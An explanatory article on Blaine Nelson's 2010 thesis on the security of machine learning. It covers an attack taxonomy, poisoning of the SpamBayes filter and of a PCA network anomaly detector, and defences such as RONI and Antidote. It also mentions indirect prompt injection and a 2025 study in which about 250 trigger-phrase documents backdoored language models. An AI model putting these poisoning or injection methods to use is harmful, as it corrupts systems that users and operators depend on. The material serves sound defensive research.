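# Blaine Nelson's 2010 thesis on machine learning in adversarial environments

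## The thesis and its method for describing threats to a learner

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* is Blaine Nelson's doctoral thesis in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthony Joseph supervised the 244-page thesis, which appeared in November 2010. It is about the security of machine learning. A learner is a program that builds its decision rule from example data, and Nelson studies what happens when somebody tampers with the examples or probes the finished rule for mistakes.

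Nelson argues that a learner can become a liability for the system that relies on it, but that a designer who works through the threats in advance can estimate the damage, choose a learning method that keeps it small, and prevent some failures entirely. He makes this case by studying two working systems, a spam filter and a detector of anomalous network traffic, and a mathematical question about how many queries an attacker needs to get past a classifier. He uses the same method to describe the threat in all three.

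### Training, errors and stationarity

Most of the thesis concerns classifiers with two possible answers. The learner receives a training set of items labeled positive (harmful) or negative (harmless). A training algorithm $H$ turns that set into a classifier $f$, a function from items to labels, which then predicts labels for new items in the evaluation phase. A false positive is a harmless item labeled harmful, such as a colleague's email sent to the spam folder, and a false negative is a harmful item labeled harmless. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends on the application.

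Nelson concentrates on learners that choose $f$ by empirical risk minimisation. A loss function $L$ puts a number on each wrong prediction, and the algorithm looks for the classifier with the smallest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\tilde R_N(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} L(y,f(x))$$

Usually the algorithm adds a penalty for complexity, because a sufficiently flexible classifier could memorise the examples. The designer wants low loss on future items, and the average loss on past items estimates this well only if both come from the same probability distribution, which is the stationarity assumption. Ordinary mail and network traffic already change over time, which violates this assumption. An attacker violates it deliberately, either by changing the training data or by sending later items that the classifier handles badly. Nelson thinks any learner that depends on stationarity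 has this weakness, not just those that use empirical risk minimisation.

### The virus detector

Nelson had himself overlooked the problem in a project at Duke University, where he trained neural networks to recognise landmines from metal-detector readings and tested them on known mines without considering whether mine makers might change their designs. At Berkeley he built an email virus detector with Karl Chen, Steve Martin, Anil Sewani and Joseph. It monitored outgoing mail because the team expected infected machines to be easier to detect than incoming viruses. The detector reduced each message to seven numbers, including the rate of sending and the share of recent messages with attachments. A novelty detector trained only on normal mail flagged suspicious messages, and a second classifier, specific to each user, identified which of these were viral.

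The team tested the two-stage detector on six viruses, treating them as new. Alone, the novelty detector wrongly flagged between 16.5 and 18.5 per cent of normal messages. The second stage cut that to 1 per cent or less, for an overall accuracy of about 99 per cent. These results are good, but nobody had written the six viruses to evade this detector. Nelson later concluded that the two stages were less of an obstacle than the team had hoped, because a virus that fooled either one would get through. The team had also never considered that its training data might contain malicious messages.

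He took up contamination in his master's thesis of 2005, using a much simpler detector: a sphere of fixed radius $R$ around the mean of past normal data, with everything outside it counting as an anomaly. The detector retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker can therefore keep placing points at the edge of the sphere and drag its centre towards the item he wants accepted. If the detector starts with $N$ clean points and the attacker controls everything that arrives afterwards, moving the sphere a distance $D$ takes at least

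$$M \ge N\left(e^{D/R}-1\right)$$

attack points, however often the detector retrains. One radius costs about 1.7 times the original data, three radii about 19 times. That sounds reassuring, but the protection comes from never discarding old data, and the same policy leaves the detector slow to follow honest change. Nelson expects some version of this trade-off almost everywhere: methods that hold up under attack will generally do a little worse on clean data.

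### Goals, threat models and three axes

Nelson's method begins by defining two security goals for a classifier. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and false negatives violate it. The availability goal is to keep attackers from disrupting normal operation. False positives cause most of the harm to availability, because each one means the classifier has rejected a legitimate item.

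The thesis then sets out a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. It represents the attacker's goal by assigning a cost to every possible labelling of every item. For simplicity, Nelson mostly assumes that whatever hurts the defender benefits the attacker. This scheme covers both a virus writer who needs a false negative and a dishonest merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block a competitor's customers.

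The analyst can then classify the attack on three axes. The first is influence, or whether the attacker affects training. A Causative attack, now usually called poisoning, alters the training data, while an Exploratory attack, or evasion, exploits the trained classifier's mistakes without affecting training. The second axis is the security violation, which is either Integrity, where harmful items pass as harmless, or Availability, where the system becomes unusable, usually because it rejects harmless items. The third is specificity, which ranges from Targeted attacks, aimed at one particular item, to Indiscriminate attacks, aimed at a wide class of items. Nelson acknowledges that specificity is a spectrum but divides it in two for convenience, so the three axes give eight classes of attack.

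Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give an example of a Causative Integrity attack. A spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the innocent message as legitimate mail, the sales pitch is more likely to get through later. The attack is Targeted if the spammer has one fixed pitch in mind, and Indiscriminate if any of a large number of variants would do.

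In a Causative Availability attack, a spammer fills obvious spam with ordinary words until the filter associates those words with spam. Exploratory Integrity attacks are the familiar kind, such as writing "V1@gra" for "Viagra". For Exploratory Availability, Nelson imagines an attacker who forges intrusions so that they seem to come from an innocent machine, which the intrusion detector then blocks. He knew of no studies of such attacks on the learning component of a system and suspected that few people had a motive for them. However, he noted that some spam filters run slow image analysis, so a flood of pictures could delay everyone's mail.

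The scheme is useful partly because it brings together attacks from separate literatures. Newsome, Karp and Song described a "red herring" attack on Polygraph, a program that learns signatures for computer worms. The attacker puts the same irrelevant features into every malicious sample that the program trains on. Polygraph's signature then requires those features, so it no longer matches the worm once the attacker drops them. Chung and Mok attacked another signature generator, Autograph, by first behaving like an infected machine and then sending traffic that resembled legitimate requests, so that Autograph learned to block the real ones. Both attacks are Causative, but the first violates Integrity and the second violates Availability, so a defender who checked only for missed worms would not notice the damage to Autograph.

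### The learning game

Nelson writes the contest between attacker and defender as a game. The Causative version goes as follows.

1. The defender chooses a training algorithm $H$.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, $A^{(train)}$ for interfering with the training data and $A^{(eval)}$ for interfering with the data that come later.
3. $A^{(train)}$ takes the natural distribution of the data, together with $H$, and returns a training distribution. A random draw from it gives the training set $D^{(train)}$.
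4. The learner computes its classifier, $f = H(D^{(train)})$.
5. $A^{(eval)}$ takes $D^{(train)}$ and $f$, so far as the attacker knows them, and returns an evaluation distribution. A random draw from it gives the evaluation set $D^{(eval)}$.
6. The players add up the cost, $\sum L_x(f(x),y)$, over all the items in $D^{(eval)}$.

The Exploratory game leaves out $A^{(train)}$, so the training set comes from a distribution the attacker cannot influence. He can only choose what to send to the trained classifier. In the Causative game, he can influence both the classifier and the data it is tested on. In either game, the defender moves first and cannot change the algorithm after seeing the attack, which is a fairly severe condition.

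Of the three axes, Influence determines which moves are allowed, and the other two shape the cost. The subscript in $L_x$ allows the cost of an error to depend on the item. A Targeted attack puts nearly all the cost on a few items, while an Indiscriminate one spreads it widely. An Integrity attack places the cost on false negatives.

Nelson also describes a repeated game, in which the defender can adapt. Over $K$ rounds, the defender combines the predictions of several classifiers, called experts, and after each round gives more weight to those that have done well. Success is measured by regret, which is the total loss of the combination minus the total loss of the best single expert. Some algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than $K$, so their average regret per round shrinks towards zero even when the attacker picks the data. An attack then has to work against every expert to succeed.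 But regret is measured relative to the best expert, so the combination still fails if all the experts fail together.

### What the attacker can change, and what he knows

The game is meaningful only once the analyst specifies the limits on $A^{(train)}$ and $A^{(eval)}$. If an attacker controls all the training data without restriction, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful. Nelson therefore proposes two corruption models. In the insertion model, the attacker can add a small number of items with any content. This suits email, where a spammer can write any message but can get only a limited number into the training set. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the items, but each only slightly. This suits traffic measurements, where each data point is the volume in one slice of time, so the attacker cannot add new points, and each slice also includes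 other people's traffic.

The analyst counts the attack items under the insertion model and measures the total size of the changes under the alteration model. A 1993 result by Kearns and Li, which Nelson cites, gives a rough idea of how few attack items can be enough to harm a learner. They worked in a standard mathematical model of learning and let the attacker write a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples. In general, the attacker can stop a learner from getting its error rate down to $\epsilon$ once $\beta$ reaches $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. For a target of 1 per cent error, that is just under 1 per cent of the data. The result is a worst case over learning problems, so it cannot be used to predict how a given spam filter will fare, which Nelson measures by experiment.

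The thesis also limits which classes of item an attacker can create. Outsiders can normally create only malicious items, and Nelson keeps to that assumption throughout, leaving aside insiders who corrupt the harmless examples. Another limit applies to features, the individual measurements that make up an item. A spammer has full control of a message's text, only partial control of its route and arrival time, and no control over what mail relays add to it.

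Nelson is much more generous to the attacker when it comes to knowledge. He follows Kerckhoffs' Principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. He therefore assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and has some information about the training data. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only a key secret, but a learner has no obvious equivalent of the key. The training set is a doubtful substitute because it has to resemble the real world, much of which the attacker can observe. Nelson leaves open how much secrecy it is reasonable to expect for a learning system.

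He stops short of an all-powerful attacker, because studying one reveals little about realistic opponents and could make learning look hopeless in places where it isn't. Instead he varies the attacker's information and resources, up to a worst case, and measures how much damage each level buys. The three case studies then come out like this:

| Case study | Influence | Violation | Specificity | What the attacker does |
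|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, a spam filter | Causative | Availability | Both kinds | Inserts messages into the training mail |
| Network anomaly detector | Causative | Integrity | Targeted | Adds a limited amount of traffic to the measurements |
| Near-optimal evasion | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted | Sends queries to a finished classifier |

### Whose framework it is, and what became of it

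Nelson developed this framework with others, as he acknowledges. The three axes first appeared in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a conference paper he wrote with Marco Barreno, Russell Sears, Joseph and J. D. Tygar. That paper already had all the labels, but it defined an Availability attack more broadly, as one that causes so many errors of either kind that the system is useless. The 2010 journal article added explicit security goals and a survey of published attacks. Barreno's own Berkeley dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), has the same axes, both games and several of Nelson's intrusion-detection examples. Barreno thanks Nelson as "an instrumental partner" in developing the ideas, and Nelson credits Barreno in similar terms, so there is little point in dividing credit for the taxonomy between them.

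Nelson's additions mostly concern the attacker's capabilities. The framework section of Barreno's dissertation does not include the corruption models or the limits on classes and features. Nelson also makes the attacker's training-data procedure depend explicitly on the defender's algorithm, which expresses Kerckhoffs' Principle in the notation. Both dissertations cover the attacks on SpamBayes, but only Nelson's includes the network study and the theory of evasion.

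*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a paper co-written by Nelson, merged the scheme's two games into one and added privacy as a third security violation, for attackers who use a learner's responses to infer confidential information. The book *Adversarial machine learning* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) covers privacy at length, along with near-optimal evasion and case studies of email spam and network security.

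The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference taxonomy of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still uses the Berkeley distinctions. It separates integrity violations from availability violations and classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, usually under the names poisoning and evasion. Specificity is no longer a separate axis, though it survives in the label "targeted poisoning". The attacker's knowledge, which Nelson treated as one part of the threat model, is now a dimension of its own.

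NIST's additions reflect both new attacks and new systems. Privacy compromises now form a full category, which includes membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Supply chain attacks also have a category. The availability category now includes energy-latency attacks, which exhaust a system's computing resources, a kind of attack for which Nelson found no examples in 2010. The largest change is the division between predictive AI, which covers everything in Nelson's thesis, and generative AI, which has a further category for misuse.

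The original axes are also harder to apply to generative systems. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model will later read. The attack does not affect training, so in Nelson's terms it is Exploratory, but it may not produce a misclassified item that an analyst could count as a false positive or false negative. Vassilev and colleagues list the technique under availability, integrity and privacy.

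## Testing and protecting a spam filter against poisoned training mail

The first case study is SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. Nelson chose it because it relies on learning alone. BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and the learning part of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm and differ mainly in how they split messages into tokens. Nelson expected similar attacks to work on them, though SpamAssassin's hand-written rules might reduce their effect.

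### How SpamBayes scores a message

A token is a word or other character string, such as part of a web address or header, that the filter counts as one piece of evidence. SpamBayes records only whether a token occurs in a message, not how often. Suppose the training mail contains $N^{(h)}$ ham (legitimate) messages and $N^{(s)}$ spam messages, and token $i$ occurs in $n_i^{(h)}$ and $n_i^{(s)}$ of them. Its raw spam score is

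$$P_i=\frac{N^{(h)}n_i^{(s)}}{N^{(h)}n_i^{(s)}+N^{(s)}n_i^{(h)}}$$

This estimates the probability that a message containing the token is spam, if ham and spam are equally common to begin with. The filter then pulls the score towards a neutral value $x$:

$$q_i=\frac{s}{s+n_i}\,x+\frac{n_i}{s+n_i}\,P_i$$

$n_i$ is the number of training messages that contain the token, and $s$ sets how strongly the score is pulled toward $x$. The defaults are $x=0.5$ and $s=1$. A word that has appeared in just one training message, which was spam, has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75, so a single chance occurrence does not dominate later classifications.

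To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical test that pools independent pieces of evidence. With $\tau$ tokens,

$$S=1-\chi^2_{2\tau}\Big(-2\sum_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

where $\chi^2_{2\tau}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2\tau$ degrees of freedom. $S$ is close to 1 when the token scores are high. A matching quantity $H$, with $1-q_i$ in place of $q_i$, measures the evidence for ham. The final score is $(S+1-H)/2$. By default, the filter returns ham for scores up to 0.15, spam for scores above 0.9, and "unsure" for anything in between. Nelson treats ham marked unsure as nearly as bad as ham marked spam, because the user has to search through the unsure messages to find it.

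### Why correctly labeled spam does harm

Nelson assumes that the victim, a person or an organisation, regularly retrains the filter on incoming mail, so an attacker can add messages to the training set by sending them. The attacker controls the body of each message but not the headers, and the victim always labels the message as spam. This contamination assumption is a restricted form of the insertion model. Careful labeling does not protect the filter, because the spam label is correct. The message is unsolicited mail from a stranger and may even carry a real advertisement. The harm comes from the ordinary words in the message, which the filter now counts as evidence of spam.

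An attacker can change a rare word's score much more easily than a common word's. The following example applies the two formulas above to figures that are not Nelson's. Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. A token that occurs in two ham messages and no spam scores about 0.17. Training on ten attack messages that contain it raises the score to about 0.81, and training on 101 raises it to about 0.98. A token that occurs in 1,000 ham and 200 spam messages also starts at about 0.17, but the same 101 attack messages raise it only to about 0.23, because they add little to the 1,200 earlier observations. However, any one rare word is unlikely to appear in a future message, so the attacker needs to include a great many of them.

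Ideally, the attacker would put every possible token into every attack message. Adding a token raises its score without changing the scores of the others, and a higher token score nearly always raises the score of any message that contains the token. No real email could be that long, so Nelson simulates this "optimal" attack as an upper limit and designs three practical ones.

In the dictionary attack, the attacker only needs to know what language the victim uses. He fills his messages with a whole dictionary, hoping that the filter will mark so much legitimate mail as spam that the victim turns it off, or at least has to look through the spam folder and sees the advertisements there. The focused attack targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its wording, including the names of companies, products and employees, and sends spam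 containing those words.

The pseudospam attack instead aims to get the attacker's own spam delivered. The attacker sends harmless text, such as passages from newspaper articles, under headers typical of his spam. If the victim trains on these messages as ham, later spam with similar headers gets through. This scenario drops the assumption that all attack mail is trained as spam, and Nelson considers it less compelling than the other two.

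### The damage at 1 per cent contamination

Nelson ran his experiments on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 92,189 messages and is based on Enron's email archive. Most of the results come from inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. He used ten-fold cross-validation, which meant dividing each inbox into ten parts, training the filter on nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until he had tested on every part. He gave the attack mail headers from real spam to keep it realistic.

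These are the results for the dictionary attacks after 101 attack messages, or 1 per cent of the training mail:

| Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 commonest tokens in Usenet discussion groups | 37% |
| The 25,000 commonest Usenet tokens | 19% |
| The Aspell English dictionary, 98,568 words | 18% |

The choice of words matters more than their number. The Usenet list did as much damage as a dictionary four times as long because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

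The figure of 1 per cent understates the attack's size because the attack messages are so long. When they make up 2 per cent of the training mail, the shorter Usenet list contributes about 1.8 times as many tokens as the entire clean training set, and the Aspell dictionary about seven times as many. A limit on message size might block such messages while affecting little legitimate mail, since fewer than 1 per cent of ham messages in the corpus exceed 5,000 tokens. However, the corpus lacks many of the original attachments, so real mail may be longer, and an attacker could split the dictionary across more messages.

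Nelson tested the focused attack on 20 target messages in each of ten folds. When the attacker knew half of a target's tokens, the filter classified 75 per cent of targets as spam and the rest as unsure. In a separate test, in which the attacker again knew half of the tokens and contamination was 1 per cent, the filter classified more than 90 per cent of targets as spam or unsure. Partial knowledge is enough because the attack raises the scores of the words it includes by much more than it lowers the scores of the rest.

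These results are much worse for the defender than the first published ones. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, an April 2008 workshop paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, reported that adding 100 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox made the filter misclassify the target only 32 per cent of the time. The thesis changed the method so that the attacker knows a fixed share of the target's tokens, instead of guessing each one with a fixed probability, and every target has more than 100 tokens. Nelson considers the new tests more accurate, but they don't cover short messages.

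The pseudospam attack was also effective when its extra assumption held and the victim filed the attack messages as legitimate mail. Contaminating 1 per cent of the training mail raised the share of the attacker's spam that SpamBayes failed to recognise from about 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent. If the victim filed the attack messages as spam instead, the filter still became worse at recognising ordinary spam, with error rates approaching 15 per cent.

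### What filter developers made of it

Developers had been arguing about poisoned spam filters for years. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews the evidence, including two attacks on the filter POPFile that its creator, John Graham-Cumming, had presented at a conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a hidden remote image that reported back if the user opened the message, and so learned which words helped spam get past the filter. The second attack worked, but the user could stop it by turning off remote images.

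He also tested a new attack that dilutes the scores of real spam words with a flood of spam messages, each containing one meaningless word. The attack took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning is real but "either impractical or defeatable". Later that year, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) described a one-word attack on POPFile in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*.

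Those attacks were meant to get spam delivered. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, by Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), describes the closest forerunner of the dictionary attack, which was meant to make filters reject good mail. They added 100 words, drawn from the 1,000 most common in English, to the body of each spam message in a test collection. Precision, the share of messages marked spam that really were spam, fell from 85 to 67 per cent in one filter and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. They doubted that anyone could do this in practice, because all the largest spammers would have to cooperate, and any who didn't would get more of their own mail delivered. Established filters, they argued, would also change slowly because they had already been trained on so much clean mail.

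The Berkeley attack weakens both objections. One sender can put an entire dictionary into each message, and the filter has little earlier training data on the rare words for the attack to outweigh.

Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, co-wrote the 2004 report with two others. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that the Berkeley team's work was very similar to that report and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message, and thought the team's main defence might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something like this defence intuitively when he trained a filter by hand.

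Nelson's 2010 thesis gives some evidence that real attackers may have tried to poison spam filters. He reproduces four messages his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, all strings of unrelated words that advertised nothing. He calls them suspiciously similar to his attacks, but acknowledges that they were too few to poison a large commercial filter.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) is a defence that measures how each new message affects a small test filter and discards the message if the filter becomes markedly worse. Nelson ran it on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam.

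1. Set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages from the existing training mail for calibration.
2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
3. For each suspect message, train two filters on every training set, one with the message and one without it.
4. Run both filters on the matching quiz set, and average the change in correctly classified ham and in correctly classified spam over the three pairs.
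5. Do the same for the calibration messages, and find the median and standard deviation of their effects.
6. Reject the suspect message if its effect on either ham or spam is more than three standard deviations below the median.

RONI rejected every dictionary message, whichever word list it came from. Each was more than five standard deviations from the median, so the threshold did not need to be chosen precisely. Under the simulated optimal attack, RONI raised the share of ham correctly classified from 4.6 per cent to 95 per cent.

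Even without an attack, RONI rejected 2.8 per cent of normal ham and 3.1 per cent of normal spam, and correctly classified ham fell from 97 or 98 per cent (the thesis gives both figures) to 95. Correctly classified spam rose from 80 to 87 per cent, which suggests that training on some ordinary messages harms the filter more than it helps. Nelson warns that the many rounds of training take a lot of computation, and that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look so unlike earlier spam.

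RONI did badly against the focused attack. It caught 7 per cent of attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's tokens and 25 per cent when the attacker knew all of them. Unlike a dictionary message, which damages mail of every kind and so causes visible harm in the quiz set, a focused message damages one future email that may have little in common with the quiz messages. The attack is slightly easier to catch when the attacker knows more of the target, because more of the attack message's words also occur in other people's mail. The next table gives the share of targets that the filter still accepted as ham at 1 per cent contamination.

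| Target's tokens known to the attacker | Accepted without RONI | Accepted with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

With half the tokens known, the undefended filter marked only 23 per cent of targets as spam here, compared with 75 per cent in the 10,000-message tests, and marked most of the others as unsure. Nelson does not explain the gap or give the attack size for the 75 per cent figure. The gap may be partly due to the number of attack messages. In a 1,000-message inbox, 1 per cent is only about ten messages, enough to raise a previously unseen token's score to 0.95, whereas 101 messages would raise it to 0.995.

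Dictionary attacks, by contrast, did more damage in small inboxes. The Aspell attack made the filter misclassify about a third of ham in the small inboxes and 18 per cent in the large ones, perhaps because a filter trained on less mail has seen more words only rarely. Both sets of percentages may differ for inboxes of other sizes.

The 2008 paper tested a second defence, which reset the cut-offs for ham and spam to suit the poisoned scores. This defence kept ham out of the spam folder but marked almost all spam as unsure, even when 1 per cent of the training mail was poisoned.

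### Later attacks on defences of this kind

RONI judges messages one at a time, and an attacker can exploit that. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents StingRay, a targeted attack that starts from harmless items, gives each a few features of the target, and drops any that would do noticeable damage alone. The remaining items change the target's classification only in combination.

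Suciu and colleagues tried RONI on a detector of Android malware and on a program that predicts which software flaws people will exploit, and it reversed none of the successful attacks on either. The malware result is based on 97 attacks, because RONI often ran out of time on the others. They had also adapted RONI to work without a clean set of held-out data, so the version they tested differed somewhat from Nelson's. A variant that was given the misclassified item and searched for training items that might have caused the error reversed between 15 and 40 per cent of attacks across three applications. This variant could help an investigator after an attack, but a filter cannot use it to protect messages it has not yet received.

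RONI is one of a group of defences, known as data sanitisation, that remove suspicious items before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five others, which discard, for example, items unusually far from the average of their class or from their nearest neighbours. They placed their poisoned items close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal, and used optimisation to find positions that would get past the defences. With 3 per cent poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron mail from 3 to 24 per cent. Older attacks that ignored the defences failed against them, so a defence that has stopped only such attacks may give false confidence.

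The work follows a line of research that Nelson helped start. Koh and colleagues write that Battista Biggio, Nelson and Pavel Laskov, in a 2012 paper, were the first to poison support vector machines, a common type of classifier, by repeatedly adjusting each attack item in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

The 2018 study gave its attackers generous advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set. It did not test RONI, which it put in a separate group because RONI needs training data known to be clean. Such data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and a defender with enough of it could train on that alone. Nelson takes the other approach for the network detector, keeping the suspect data and using a learning method that extreme values cannot shift far.

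### Percentages and counts

All these experiments express the attacker's strength as a share of the training data, but a study from October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute gives a reason to count attack items as well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to train the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It is still unknown whether this holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour.

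SpamBayes is a far simpler learner, but its formulas have a similar effect on rare words. If the inbox in the earlier calculation grows to 100,000 messages and the rare token still occurs in only two of them, 101 attack messages again raise its score to about 0.98, though they make up only 0.1 per cent of the mail. The score of a common word, whose count grows with the inbox, would hardly change. A percentage of attack mail that is safe in a small training set may therefore be unsafe in a large one, where an attacker who cannot write 1 per cent of the collection may still easily write a few hundred documents.

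## Testing and protecting a network anomaly detector against poisoned traffic

In the second case study, the attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. The flood has to cross an internet provider's backbone network without setting off its anomaly detector. He prepares with a Causative Integrity attack, poisoning the detector's training data so that it will miss the flood.

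Benjamin Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues published this work in *Antidote*, a 2009 paper for the Internet Measurement Conference, a year before the thesis. Rubinstein was the first author. In the thesis, Nelson thanks him for "critical contributions" and refers readers to Rubinstein's 2010 dissertation for a fuller account of the attacks that last several weeks.

### How the detector learns normal traffic

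Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector in 2004. A flow is the traffic that enters a backbone network at one access point and leaves at another. The operator wants to know the volume of every flow, but can more easily measure the total on each link, which carries many flows. Nelson's data come from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 access points and therefore 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same point. Each five-minute interval gives a list $x$ of 54 link volumes.

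These 54 numbers do not vary independently, because a few large flows dominate the links. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In Abilene, four directions capture most of the variance, and together they span the "normal subspace". The detector subtracts the mean $c$ from each new measurement and removes whatever lies in the normal subspace. It raises an alarm if the remainder, called the residual, is too large:

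$$\left\|(I-VV^\top)(x-c)\right\|^2>Q_\beta$$

The columns of $V$ are the four directions. The threshold $Q_\beta$, known as the Q-statistic, is set so that a share $\beta$ of normal measurements should exceed it, assuming the residuals are Gaussian. Traffic patterns drift, so the detector retrains every week.

### How chaff hides a flood

To picture the attack in two dimensions, suppose each five-minute slot is a dot on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the general level of traffic, and the vertical axis shows traffic on the route the attacker plans to use. The normal dots form a long, flat cloud, and PCA fits a nearly horizontal line through it. A flood on the chosen route moves that slot's dot straight up, away from the line, and its distance from the line is the residual.

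If the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic, or chaff, along that route during the training week, the dots spread out vertically and the line tilts towards the vertical to capture the new variance. A later flood moves a dot partly along the line. If the line has tilted by 60 degrees, the flood adds only half its size to the residual. The chaff has to vary because a constant amount in every slot would lift all the dots equally, and the detector would cancel it by subtracting the mean.

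The attacker controls some customers' machines or a router at the entry point. Under the alteration model he can add traffic, but he cannot delay or discard other people's traffic or falsify the measurements. Nelson compares three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker decides at random, slot by slot, whether to send a fixed amount of chaff. A locally informed attacker can see the current volume $x_s$ on the entry link, and sends

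$$\left(\max\{0,\;x_s-\alpha\}\right)^{\theta}$$

where $\alpha$ is typically the flow's average volume and $\theta$ sets the strength of the attack. He therefore sends most when traffic is already heavy, which stretches the spread further. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

No real attacker could do all that, as Nelson acknowledges, but the global case gives an idea of the most that added variance can achieve. The attacker has a fixed budget of chaff and wants to hide the largest possible flood on flow $q$. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Nelson simplifies it to

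$$\max_{A\ge 0}\;\left\|(\hat X+A)R_q\right\|^2$$

where $\hat X$ is the training traffic with its mean removed, $A$ is the chaff and $R_q$ marks the links that flow $q$ uses. The solution puts all the chaff on the target flow's own links. The attacker might have expected to do better by disturbing one of the large flows that shape the normal subspace, but this result suggests otherwise. A locally informed attacker is thus already sending chaff to the right place, and lacks only the wider view that would help him time it. The simplification assumes that traffic varies equally along each of the main directions, which is not true of real networks.

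### The damage from one week of chaff

Nelson trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. He chose these two weeks because PCA missed the fewest attacks in them. He simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the week's 2,016 time slots, and poisoned one target flow at a time.

Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent with a locally informed attacker and 38 per cent with a globally informed one. The eight-fold and ten-fold increases mentioned in the thesis's introduction apply only to this amount of chaff. The uninformed attacker did the least damage. With 30 per cent chaff, the globally informed attacker got about 90 per cent of floods past the detector, but Nelson expects that the operator would probably notice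 so much extra traffic.

An operator could lower the alarm threshold to catch more floods, but this would also cause more false alarms. Nelson therefore also compared detectors across all possible thresholds, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. With 20 per cent locally informed chaff, PCA was already close to random guessing, so no threshold would have made it effective. The false-alarm rates are estimates because the Abilene data may contain unlabeled anomalies. Nelson counted false alarms only in time slots where traffic was close to a smoothed forecast.

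The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were poorly protected even without poisoning, because they lay so close to the normal subspace that a flood on either added little to the residual. An attacker who could not poison the detector could exploit this weakness only when targeting one of those two flows.

### Antidote

Extreme values can easily tilt PCA because it looks for directions of high variance, and variance squares each value's distance from the mean. Robust statistics studies estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move far. One measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the share of the data that an adversary must control to change an estimate arbitrarily. A single value can do this to the standard deviation, however large the data set. The median absolute deviation (MAD) has a breakdown point of 50 per cent, the highest possible.

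The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the median is 12, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the MAD is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, the median is still 12, the distances become 2, 1, 0, 1 and 988, and the MAD is still 1, but the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 442.

Antidote is a version of the detector with robust replacements for its main parts. It centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements, instead of the mean. It then looks for the directions in which the data have the largest MAD. No efficient exact method exists for this, so Nelson uses PCA-Grid, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007:

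1. Start with any direction as the current best.
2. Take one coordinate axis, try evenly spaced angles in the plane that contains it and the current best direction, and keep the angle that gives the largest MAD.
3. Do the same with every other axis, then repeat the whole round over a narrower range of angles.
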